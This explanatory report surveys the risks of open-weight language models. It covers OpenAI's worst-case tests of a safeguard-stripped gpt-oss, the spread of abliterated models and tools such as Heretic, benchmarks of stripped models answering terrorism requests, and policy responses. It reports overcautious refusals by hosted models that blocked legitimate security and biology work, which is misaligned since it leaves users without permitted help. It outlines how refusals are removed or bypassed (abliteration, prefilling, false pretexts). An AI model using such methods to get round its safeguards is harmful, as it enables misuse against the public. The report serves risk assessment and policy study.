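Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated potential harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests before anyone tampered with it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company assumed that attackers would strip its safeguards, so they built and tested the kind of version an attacker would make. They describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

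OpenAI tested whether an attacker could make gpt-oss dangerous by the company's own standard, and how much risk that version would add beyond the models people could already download.

### The standard and the imagined attacker

OpenAI judges its models against its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on abilities that could cause severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI already treated its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology.

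The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with about 117 billion weights, on biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from High capability in that area and they didn't expect fine-tuning to change that.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% with no loss of general ability. They then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They did not release either copy.

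### Biology results

The main comparison was with a no-refusals version of o3, a leading OpenAI hosted model at the time. The table combines the paper's results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, level with other open models |
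| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, about level with o3 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above other open models |

The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from web browsing.

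On the multiple-choice test, the paper puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while the model card ranks o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind o3. The paper's tests used a near-final version of the model, which may explain the difference, but gaps this small mean little.

### Cybersecurity results

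For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the copy trained for hacking scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks that require a complete attack, and no model completed such an attack unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or managing time badly, which training on hacking did little to fix.

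An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, the researchers fitted this curve to their results:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, and if it is smaller, the model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. If p is 0.2, at least one of six independent attempts succeeds 74% of the time, but with α = 0.3 it takes about 390 attempts to reach the same rate. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

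### A small margin below an unpublished threshold

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The conclusion leaves less room for error than it might seem to. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a model slightly weaker than o3 is not far below it either. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, which made the fourth, on errors in published lab procedures, especially important.

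Whether the models outperform experts also depends on which expert score is used. On the multiple-choice test, the models beat a strong individual expert but not the experts' most common answers. OpenAI has not published which scores a model would have to beat to count as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not how OpenAI reached its conclusion from them.

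The threshold is about help to novices, but no novice took part in these tests. Most of the tests used harmless questions that stand in for difficult steps in making a weapon. A high score doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory, and a model that scores just below an expert could still help a novice.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's other question concerned marginal risk:

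marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

The second term includes everything people can already use, such as search engines, textbooks and other models. If a new model only repeats what they offer, its release adds little risk, however alarming its answers look. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this approach for open-weight models and found too little research to measure the marginal risk of misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps:

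1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The gpt-oss study specifies its attacker carefully, compares test scores and discusses its uncertainties. It contains little about defences, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and the researchers acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk.

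OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers didn't fine-tune the three models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models can do. This supports OpenAI's conclusion, because gpt-oss would add even less risk if existing models were more capable than they scored.

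The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence of low marginal risk. The researchers used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a hosted model through jailbreaks. But OpenAI keeps control of o3 and not gpt-oss, so the two models can carry different risks even if they score the same.

#### Each release raises the baseline

The baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then the other two Chinese models came out, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with its fine-tuned version. The release of their weights lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss. Gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer, and it raised that baseline on unpublished lab procedures.

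If a score of 80 marks unacceptable danger and the best open model scores 65, five releases that each raise the best score by 3 points will reach 80, although no developer added more than 3. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both, since its High threshold doesn't depend on what other companies have released.

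*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the problem as a choice between comparing a model with a world without modern AI systems and comparing it with the most dangerous models already available. If developers make the second comparison, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. AI companies' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

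Some companies' policies also let them weaken their own safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that companies can't easily measure a rival's capabilities or safeguards. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to them even if it has no new abilities. And one company's decision could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once.

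### Could outsiders get more out of gpt-oss later?

The tests estimated what an attacker could do with the methods of mid-2025, but the weights will remain available indefinitely. OpenAI's researchers say the tests may have fallen short, partly because the specialist training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and because the tools around the model were simple. However, having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise the scores.

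OpenAI's testers also had advantages that most attackers lack, including the company's own training software and staff. But those advantages may shrink. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that AI developers are trying to build models that can do AI research, and such models could help an attacker with the engineering, leaving money as the main obstacle.

The study also didn't consider attackers with more resources than the one it assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the weights. Anyone could download the retrained model, including people who couldn't have produced it themselves.

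### Who checks the developer

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked highly urgent. The test on unpublished lab procedures resulted from this review.

METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

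OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, chose the reviewers and decided to release gpt-oss. Outside review improved the tests, but nobody outside the company had the power to stop the release. SecureBio has since published principles for its assessments, building on a shared standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators.

### What other developers do

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers decide for themselves whether to release weights, with no shared standards. Google told the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times reprinted, that its open models undergo "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company assesses its open models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and doesn't release those that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither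 statement mentions testing a copy of the model with its safeguards removed.

The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, after selected security partners had tested it. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On a test of finding flaws it scored 84.5, barely above two leading hosted models at 83.8 and 83.6. The release therefore adds a lot compared with Z.ai's previous model but little compared with the best hosted ones, so a claim about its marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline.

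Anthropic later tested the published model, GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also made an abliterated copy and found that it could weaken the refusals while the model still did most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells competing hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. A two-week delay gave defenders some time to prepare but didn't make the weights harder to alter.

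Z.ai staff also helped to write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. The framework calls worst-case tests under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It recommends full release only if the risk is acceptable for modified versions too, and restricted or staged release at the next level of risk. It also recommends a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models, which keep their filters and monitoring. It doesn't report the results of any worst-case tests on GLM-5.3.

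### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", even if they have an open licence. According to Tse and colleagues, developers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and takes the developer's release plans into account. Refusal training alone would not meet that standard on downloadable weights, so the developer would need other grounds for calling the risk acceptable.

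Someone who modifies a model can also take on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Abliteration barely changes generality or capabilities, but it could plausibly change systemic risk. Even if the rule applies, a regulator would have to find the person, who may have uploaded the file anonymously.

Elsewhere the rules are looser or still under debate. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, encourages developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and inform users of the risks. In the United States, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed allowing open release only for low-risk frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that such rules would burden open models most, and that society can also protect itself in other ways, such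 as fixing software flaws and controlling the materials for weapons. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for harm from a modified model.

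## The spread of stripped models, 2024 to 2026

Lermen and colleagues kept their stripped copy of Llama 2-Chat 70B to themselves in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download thousands of stripped models for free, and a start-up was offering online access to one too large for most people to run at home.

### From a hobby to automated tools

Hobbyists were already sharing "uncensored" models in 2023. They usually made them by fine-tuning, often on ordinary chat data with the refusals deleted. The method wasn't thorough. Dolphin 3.0, a later model of this kind, kept many of its refusals in Orr's test for Alice.

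Abliteration reached hobbyists in mid-2024, around the time Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction. The word combines "ablation" and "obliteration". Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024, according to NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

Automated tools followed in 2025. News organisations most often mention Heretic, by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, which the Financial Times used in its ten-minute test. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that removing a model's guardrails used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. The laptop claim is true only of small models. Alice found that Heretic had become more popular since February 2026.

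Stripped versions also appear sooner than in 2024, when a stripped Llama 3 70B took 20 days to appear after the model's release. In October 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported that abliterated versions of popular open-weight models now appear in less than three days. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes the findings. Over the summer, the group found copies of an Alibaba model, advertised as abliterated, within a day of the original's release. It ran one on a laptop, and the copy answered requests about a biological toxin and explosives.

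### Counting stripped models and downloads

Four published counts give an idea of the scale, but they measure different things.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | NPR |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | NPR |
| More than 3,500 | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, wherever people posted them | Weidmann, in The Irish Times |
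| More than 29,000 | Late September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards | Tech Against Terrorism, in CBS News |

Going by the first two figures, the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face appears to have risen tenfold in two years or less. The figures are rough because they probably depend on what uploaders call their models. The same stripped model can also appear several times, because people compress it to different sizes and upload each one separately. Hugging Face grew over the period too, so the share of its models that are abliterated rose by less than the number did.

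The figures of 29,000 and 6,000 are hard to reconcile. NPR cites research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The research found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those stripped by other methods. If so, the total in May should have been below 12,000. Four months of growth could explain some of the gap, but the wider category probably explains more, since uploaders can advertise almost any model as uncensored.

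Weidmann also told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with his tool 13 million times, according to The Irish Times. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of them. Nobody has independently checked the claim, and he has an interest in showing that the tool is popular. Download counts also overstate the number of users, because one person may download several versions, automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and some people never run what they download.

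### Abliteration.ai and the stripped GLM-5.3

Few people could run a stripped GLM-5.3 themselves, because running it at a workable speed would take enormous computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Abliteration.ai is a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025. On 31 August 2026, three days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the company launched a version of the model without many of the usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch article.

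The choice of GLM-5.3 is significant because the model is good at hacking. In the Chrome test described earlier, it produced almost as many working attacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware also reports a second Anthropic test, which measured whether a model could take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a view of the model similar to Anthropic's.

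When Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, the refusal rate fell to 6%, from a level similar to that of Anthropic's own models. The smaller Flash version refused 14%. These figures are for Anthropic's copy, which may differ from the one Abliteration.ai sells. A deceptive prompt got past the unmodified GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% of the time, and prefilling did so 92% of the time. Abliteration is therefore a moderate gain in reliability for someone who already has the weights, but Abliteration.ai's service makes a much bigger difference to a customer who has never heard of prefilling.

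The company says on its website that it removed only the part of GLM-5.3 that refuses, leaving the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. Neither news report mentions an independent test. The claim could be roughly right for coding, since some abliterated models lost little in the studies above, but Fafuła found changes in tone and judgement even on tasks that never triggered refusals.

Abliteration.ai keeps some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't produce images or video. The company also offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own rules, and says it is working on preventing violence. According to SC Media, the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

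Selling access to a stripped model spreads it to more people, but the company runs the model on servers it controls, so it has the same powers as any other provider of a hosted model. Downloaded copies have no such point of control. A regulator would also know whom to contact, which is rarely true when an anonymous user uploads a file.

### What stripped models will answer

Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to each of 134 models in the largest published test of how models respond to would-be terrorists. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. CBS News reports that three in five models failed the test, which matches the 81 that gave a complete answer.

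A model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100 on a scale that weights refusals by the severity of the subject. Over hundreds of requests, a model that rarely answers is still likely to give one such answer, so the scores are more informative than the number of failures.

All 13 abliterated models failed. In one example from CBS News, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. In a smaller pilot of 27 models in July 2026, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

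Models with their safeguards intact were also more likely to help when testers gave an innocent reason for asking. Testers got a usable answer slightly less than 2% of the time when they claimed to be terrorists intending to commit an atrocity, and 16.9% of the time when they claimed to be safety researchers. Someone planning an attack can therefore get some help from an ordinary model by giving a false reason, but an abliterated model answers nearly everything without one.

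The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its answers may well be wrong or no better than web search results. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about encouragement than about information. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and Hunter fears the effect on a person with no other social contact. Tests of accuracy wouldn't detect this harm.

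### Evidence of actual misuse

There is very little evidence that people have used stripped models to cause serious harm. NPR collected the following examples:

- Several accounts on X said that they had used abliterated models to make pornography.
- A user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get past a model's guardrails in order to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Alice found the exchange.
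- A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported the claim.

All three are things people said online. The person in the chat room may have been boasting, and NPR's account doesn't confirm which model they used or whether the answer was any good. The forum exchange shows that criminals were interested in the tool, but not that a scam followed.

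A statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) goes further, describing NCITE as finding that extremists are increasingly turning to models without guardrails. Tech Against Terrorism's October report is more cautious. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models. The group campaigns for tighter rules on stripped models, so it had a strong reason to publish any such evidence.

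The group's finding probably concerns stripped models in particular, because the group also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which AI of any kind helped with the planning. In July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Ordinary chatbots could account for many of these cases. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots, with their guardrails in place, to plan mass violence and to make deepfake images of child sexual abuse.

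Misuse of stripped models is hard to detect because the models run offline on the user's own machine, so no company has a record of the requests. Prosecutions that mention AI come months or years after the alleged crime. The shortage of evidence could therefore mean that there has been little misuse or that it has gone undetected, although widespread misuse would probably have turned up on seized computers by now.

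Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, since terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with most of this but thinks that preference makes stripped models more worrying, because they are cheap and adaptable and leave no account or log behind. His reply explains why terrorists might adopt stripped models, but it isn't evidence that they have.

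### Uses by defenders and researchers

People who work in security also want models that don't refuse. Schwartz told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Devon, a co-founder of Abliteration.ai, says the service lets defenders reproduce what attackers would do so they can work as fast as possible. According to SC Media, some security firms find uncensored models valuable for testing defences, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

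People want stripped models because ordinary safeguards also block harmless work. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused innocent questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo.

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, and its staff asked advanced closed models to help investigate. Those models refused because they misclassified the work as an attack, so the staff used Chinese open-weight models instead. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, cited the episode to CBS News in arguing that nobody should equate "abliterated" with "harmful". But nothing in the account indicates that the Chinese models were stripped, so it supports the case for open-weight models more directly than the case for abliterated ones.

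The study of Gemma by Li and colleagues is more relevant, and it suggests that abliteration reduces interruptions for defenders but doesn't improve repairs. Defenders could also get fewer interruptions from a model that its developer had trained to refuse less often in legitimate security work, if they could find one.

Weidmann defends his tool on political grounds. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable for a model to say, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. This argument is strongest for opinions and controversial subjects and much weaker for instructions on making weapons, but a tool that removes refusals in general doesn't separate the two.

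### How the platforms have responded

Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known technical challenge for all open models. GitHub, which hosts Heretic, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits the security community. That policy doesn't prohibit a program that edits a model's weights. Alice hadn't told Meta, Google or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper, so these were first reactions.

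Hugging Face's position matters most because it hosts many of the stripped models. Jernite said the company moderates continuously and regularly acts against models and datasets that break its content policy. The International AI Safety Report, a review for the British government that NPR cites, notes that hosts can restrict models specifically trained for harmful purposes. An abliterated general-purpose model doesn't clearly fit that description, because the person who edited it didn't train it for any purpose.

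Tech Against Terrorism wants hosts to go further. The National quotes its proposal that companies keep modified copies that fail an independent test out of search results, recommendations and app stores, and verify the identity of anyone who wants access. CBS News describes a stricter proposal from the group, a ban on stripped models in public repositories. Jernite called the report's benchmark welcome but said some of its recommendations are "incompatible with open research" and could make the wider ecosystem less safe.

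Basing the rule on a test has an advantage over searching for the word "abliterated", which uploaders could stop using, but testing would cost money. Hadley says his group can run its benchmark for $500. If that is the price per model, testing all 29,000 repositories would cost about $14.5 million, not counting new uploads. A host could spend less by testing only popular models or by identifying duplicates.

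Removing stripped models from Hugging Face wouldn't affect copies that people already have, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms start taking down abliterated models. The rule would mostly affect casual users who find a stripped model by searching for one. Those users might include the isolated people Hunter worries about, so the rule could still be worthwhile.

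### How lawmakers have responded

On 22 April 2026, NCITE demonstrated stripped and jailbroken models to members of Congress. The House Committee on Homeland Security hosted the closed session for members of both parties. NCITE (2026) published photographs of student researchers showing representatives the models on laptops. The examples included school shootings and bombings, according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which relays Axios reporting.

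August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, said afterwards that what he had seen after briefly typing in questions was "very scary", and that Congress and the executive branch needed to work with industry on guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said that some of the software was available on a kind of black market. NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people get the models and the tools, are not black markets. Lawful companies run both sites, so a new law could reach them directly. NCITE (2026) reported on 3 September that the centre had held another demonstration on Capitol Hill before the anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

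Members said that the April session had made regulation more urgent, but the federal measures that followed deal mainly with the companies that build the most powerful models:

| Measure | Date | What it would do | Effect on stripped models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill | July 2026 | Let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI firms to slow or shut down dangerous models | Little, since no firm can shut down a downloaded copy |
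| Trump administration's testing framework | August 2026 | Have the biggest developers voluntarily submit new models for a government check before release | None, since it exempts open-source models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | September 2026 | Require government permission to develop or distribute certain advanced models | Could stop the release of the strongest weights, but probably not affect small models |

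Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the first bill, Gizmodo the second, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* the third. The Sanders bill comes closest to covering people who modify models. Its penalties of up to 20 years in prison could apply to individuals outside the companies who recklessly break the law, and it would let a new federal department order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. It was still in committee in early October 2026, and the Trump administration's emphasis on American competitiveness makes it unlikely to pass.

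Gizmodo reported in September that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. By early October, neither Congress nor the major platforms appeared to have adopted a rule specifically for stripped models. Rules for companies that sell hosted access, such as requirements to verify customers and keep logs, would be easier to enforce than rules for people who run models at home.

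## Is refusal training worthwhile on a model anyone can change?

Developers of open-weight models still train them to refuse harmful requests, although copies with the refusals removed now tend to appear within days of a release. Researchers disagree about whether this training achieves anything. The answer depends largely on how many people would look for such a copy and how easily they would find one.

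### The case for refusal training

In December 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that safety training mainly protects people who aren't trying to get round it. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it repeated offensive stereotypes so readily that nobody could sell it to the public as a chatbot. Meta released Galactica shortly before ChatGPT came out and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. A business that builds a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model needs the same protection and rarely has a reason to remove it.

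Most people probably use open-weight models as released. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at three million a month. At that rate, it would take a little over four months to match the 13 million downloads claimed for all the models made with Heretic. The comparison is rough, since some people download an original model to remove its safeguards.

The released versions also refuse about as well as hosted models. CBS News reports that, apart from abliterated models, open-weight and closed models scored similarly on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark.

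Safety training also hinders casual misuse, such as a teenager generating dozens of bullying messages. Narayanan and colleagues point out that ordinary people use finished products and lack the time or expertise to install and alter a model. A company that runs an app on an open-weight model keeps the refusals and can add filters and account bans, so training the underlying model protects users of many hosted services.

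Another argument for refusal training is that a developer is responsible for how it chooses to make its model behave in normal use, even if someone else can change that behaviour later. Narayanan and colleagues think chatbot developers can fairly disclaim some responsibility for what users get by tricking the model. That defence is weaker for open weights, because the developer published them knowing that people would strip the safeguards.

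Some content is also harmful however it is used. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety depends on much more than the model, but it makes an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and says that training systems to refuse requests for it is important.

### The case against refusal training

Narayanan and colleagues also make the main argument on the other side, that safety training is pointless against anyone who can write code or pay a small sum to have an open model fine-tuned. When they wrote this, stripping the safeguards from a large model cost up to $200. It now costs far less, and most people can download a copy with the safeguards already removed.

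One upload of a stripped model can undo refusal training for many users. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traced how these models spread on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other accounts compress the originals to run on home computers, and publish an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people. Removing an original leaves these copies in place. But three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against a few accounts could have more effect than pursuing more than a thousand producers.

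Refusals can also give developers and regulators false assurance. Llama 3.1 8B's high score on the terrorism benchmark fell sharply after abliteration, so the original score is almost no guide to what a determined user can get from the model. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't include tests of altered versions. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without such tests, developers could be rewarded for adding superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

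This is a good argument against relying on refusal scores, but a weaker one against the training itself. A developer could train the model to refuse and also publish the results for a copy with its safeguards stripped. According to The National, Tech Against Terrorism similarly wants developers to test how hard each model's safeguards are to strip and to publish the results before release.

Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines. When refusals blocked Hugging Face's staff during the July 2026 attack, they turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. A skilled team can remove an overcautious model's refusals or switch to another model, so needless refusals mostly hurt users who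 can do neither.

### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse an open-weight model. Let s be the share who obtain a stripped copy, and let d be the share of the rest who give up when the original refuses. The others get an answer anyway, perhaps by giving a false reason for asking. Refusal training then stops

1,000 × (1 − s) × d

people. The table uses invented values for both shares.

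| Share who obtain a stripped copy | People stopped if 30% of the rest give up | People stopped if 70% of the rest give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 630 |
| 50% | 150 | 350 |
| 90% | 30 | 70 |

The same training stops nine times as many people when stripped copies are hard to find as when almost everyone can get one. The table also slightly overstates the benefit of refusal training, because it counts all 1,000 people as getting help from a model without that training. Even base models don't comply with every harmful request.

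Refusal training and limits on stripped copies depend on each other. If websites made stripped copies harder to find and s fell from 50% to 30%, the number of people stopped would rise from 350 to 490 in the last column. But if the original model never refused, hiding the stripped copies would achieve nothing, because everyone could use the original. Tech Against Terrorism's proposal to keep such copies out of search results and app stores therefore works only if developers keep training models to refuse.

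The calculation counts all 1,000 people equally, which is its biggest weakness. Suppose ten of them have the skill and determination to cause serious harm, and all ten find a stripped copy. Even in the best case in the table, the training would stop 630 people but none of those ten. It could prevent a lot of harassment and petty fraud without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

A person can also switch to a model that refuses less. The share s should then include everyone who finds any model that complies, so the value of one developer's refusal training depends on what other developers release.

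### What is known about the two shares

Nobody appears to have measured either share directly. The closest evidence on s comes from 10a Labs, which found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. A language model classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, as a registry that installs models with a single command was maturing. Heretic came later and raised the number of newly stripped models from about 89 a month to about 338. The instructions for 43% of the applications include the registry, and those for 14% include direct downloads from Hugging Face.

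This suggests that people use the stripped models that are easiest to install, so small obstacles could reduce s noticeably. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the timing may be a coincidence, nobody checked the classifications against human judgement, and people who build applications are more skilled than most would-be misusers.

The evidence from image generators is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so people who wanted to make it were evidently able to find or create such models.

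The best evidence on d comes from cybercrime forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive for discussions of AI between the release of ChatGPT and December 2025. They collected 97,895 threads, closely analysed about 3,200, and then added data up to July 2026.

From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a few days or a week. Some switched to offline open-weight models, on which an old jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower, demanding to run and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails make large-scale misuse harder, especially for novices, even though people can get past them. They also say that guardrails "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

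In 2023, one forum user was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues infer from this that guardrails had made such images hard for an unskilled person to produce, and suggest that changes in the price could show how well some guardrails work.

These findings mostly concern hosted models, whose providers can keep blocking new jailbreaks. The obstacle is smaller for an open-weight model because its developer can't patch the copies people already have. The archive also covers only forums that anyone can join, and more capable criminals may work in closed groups.

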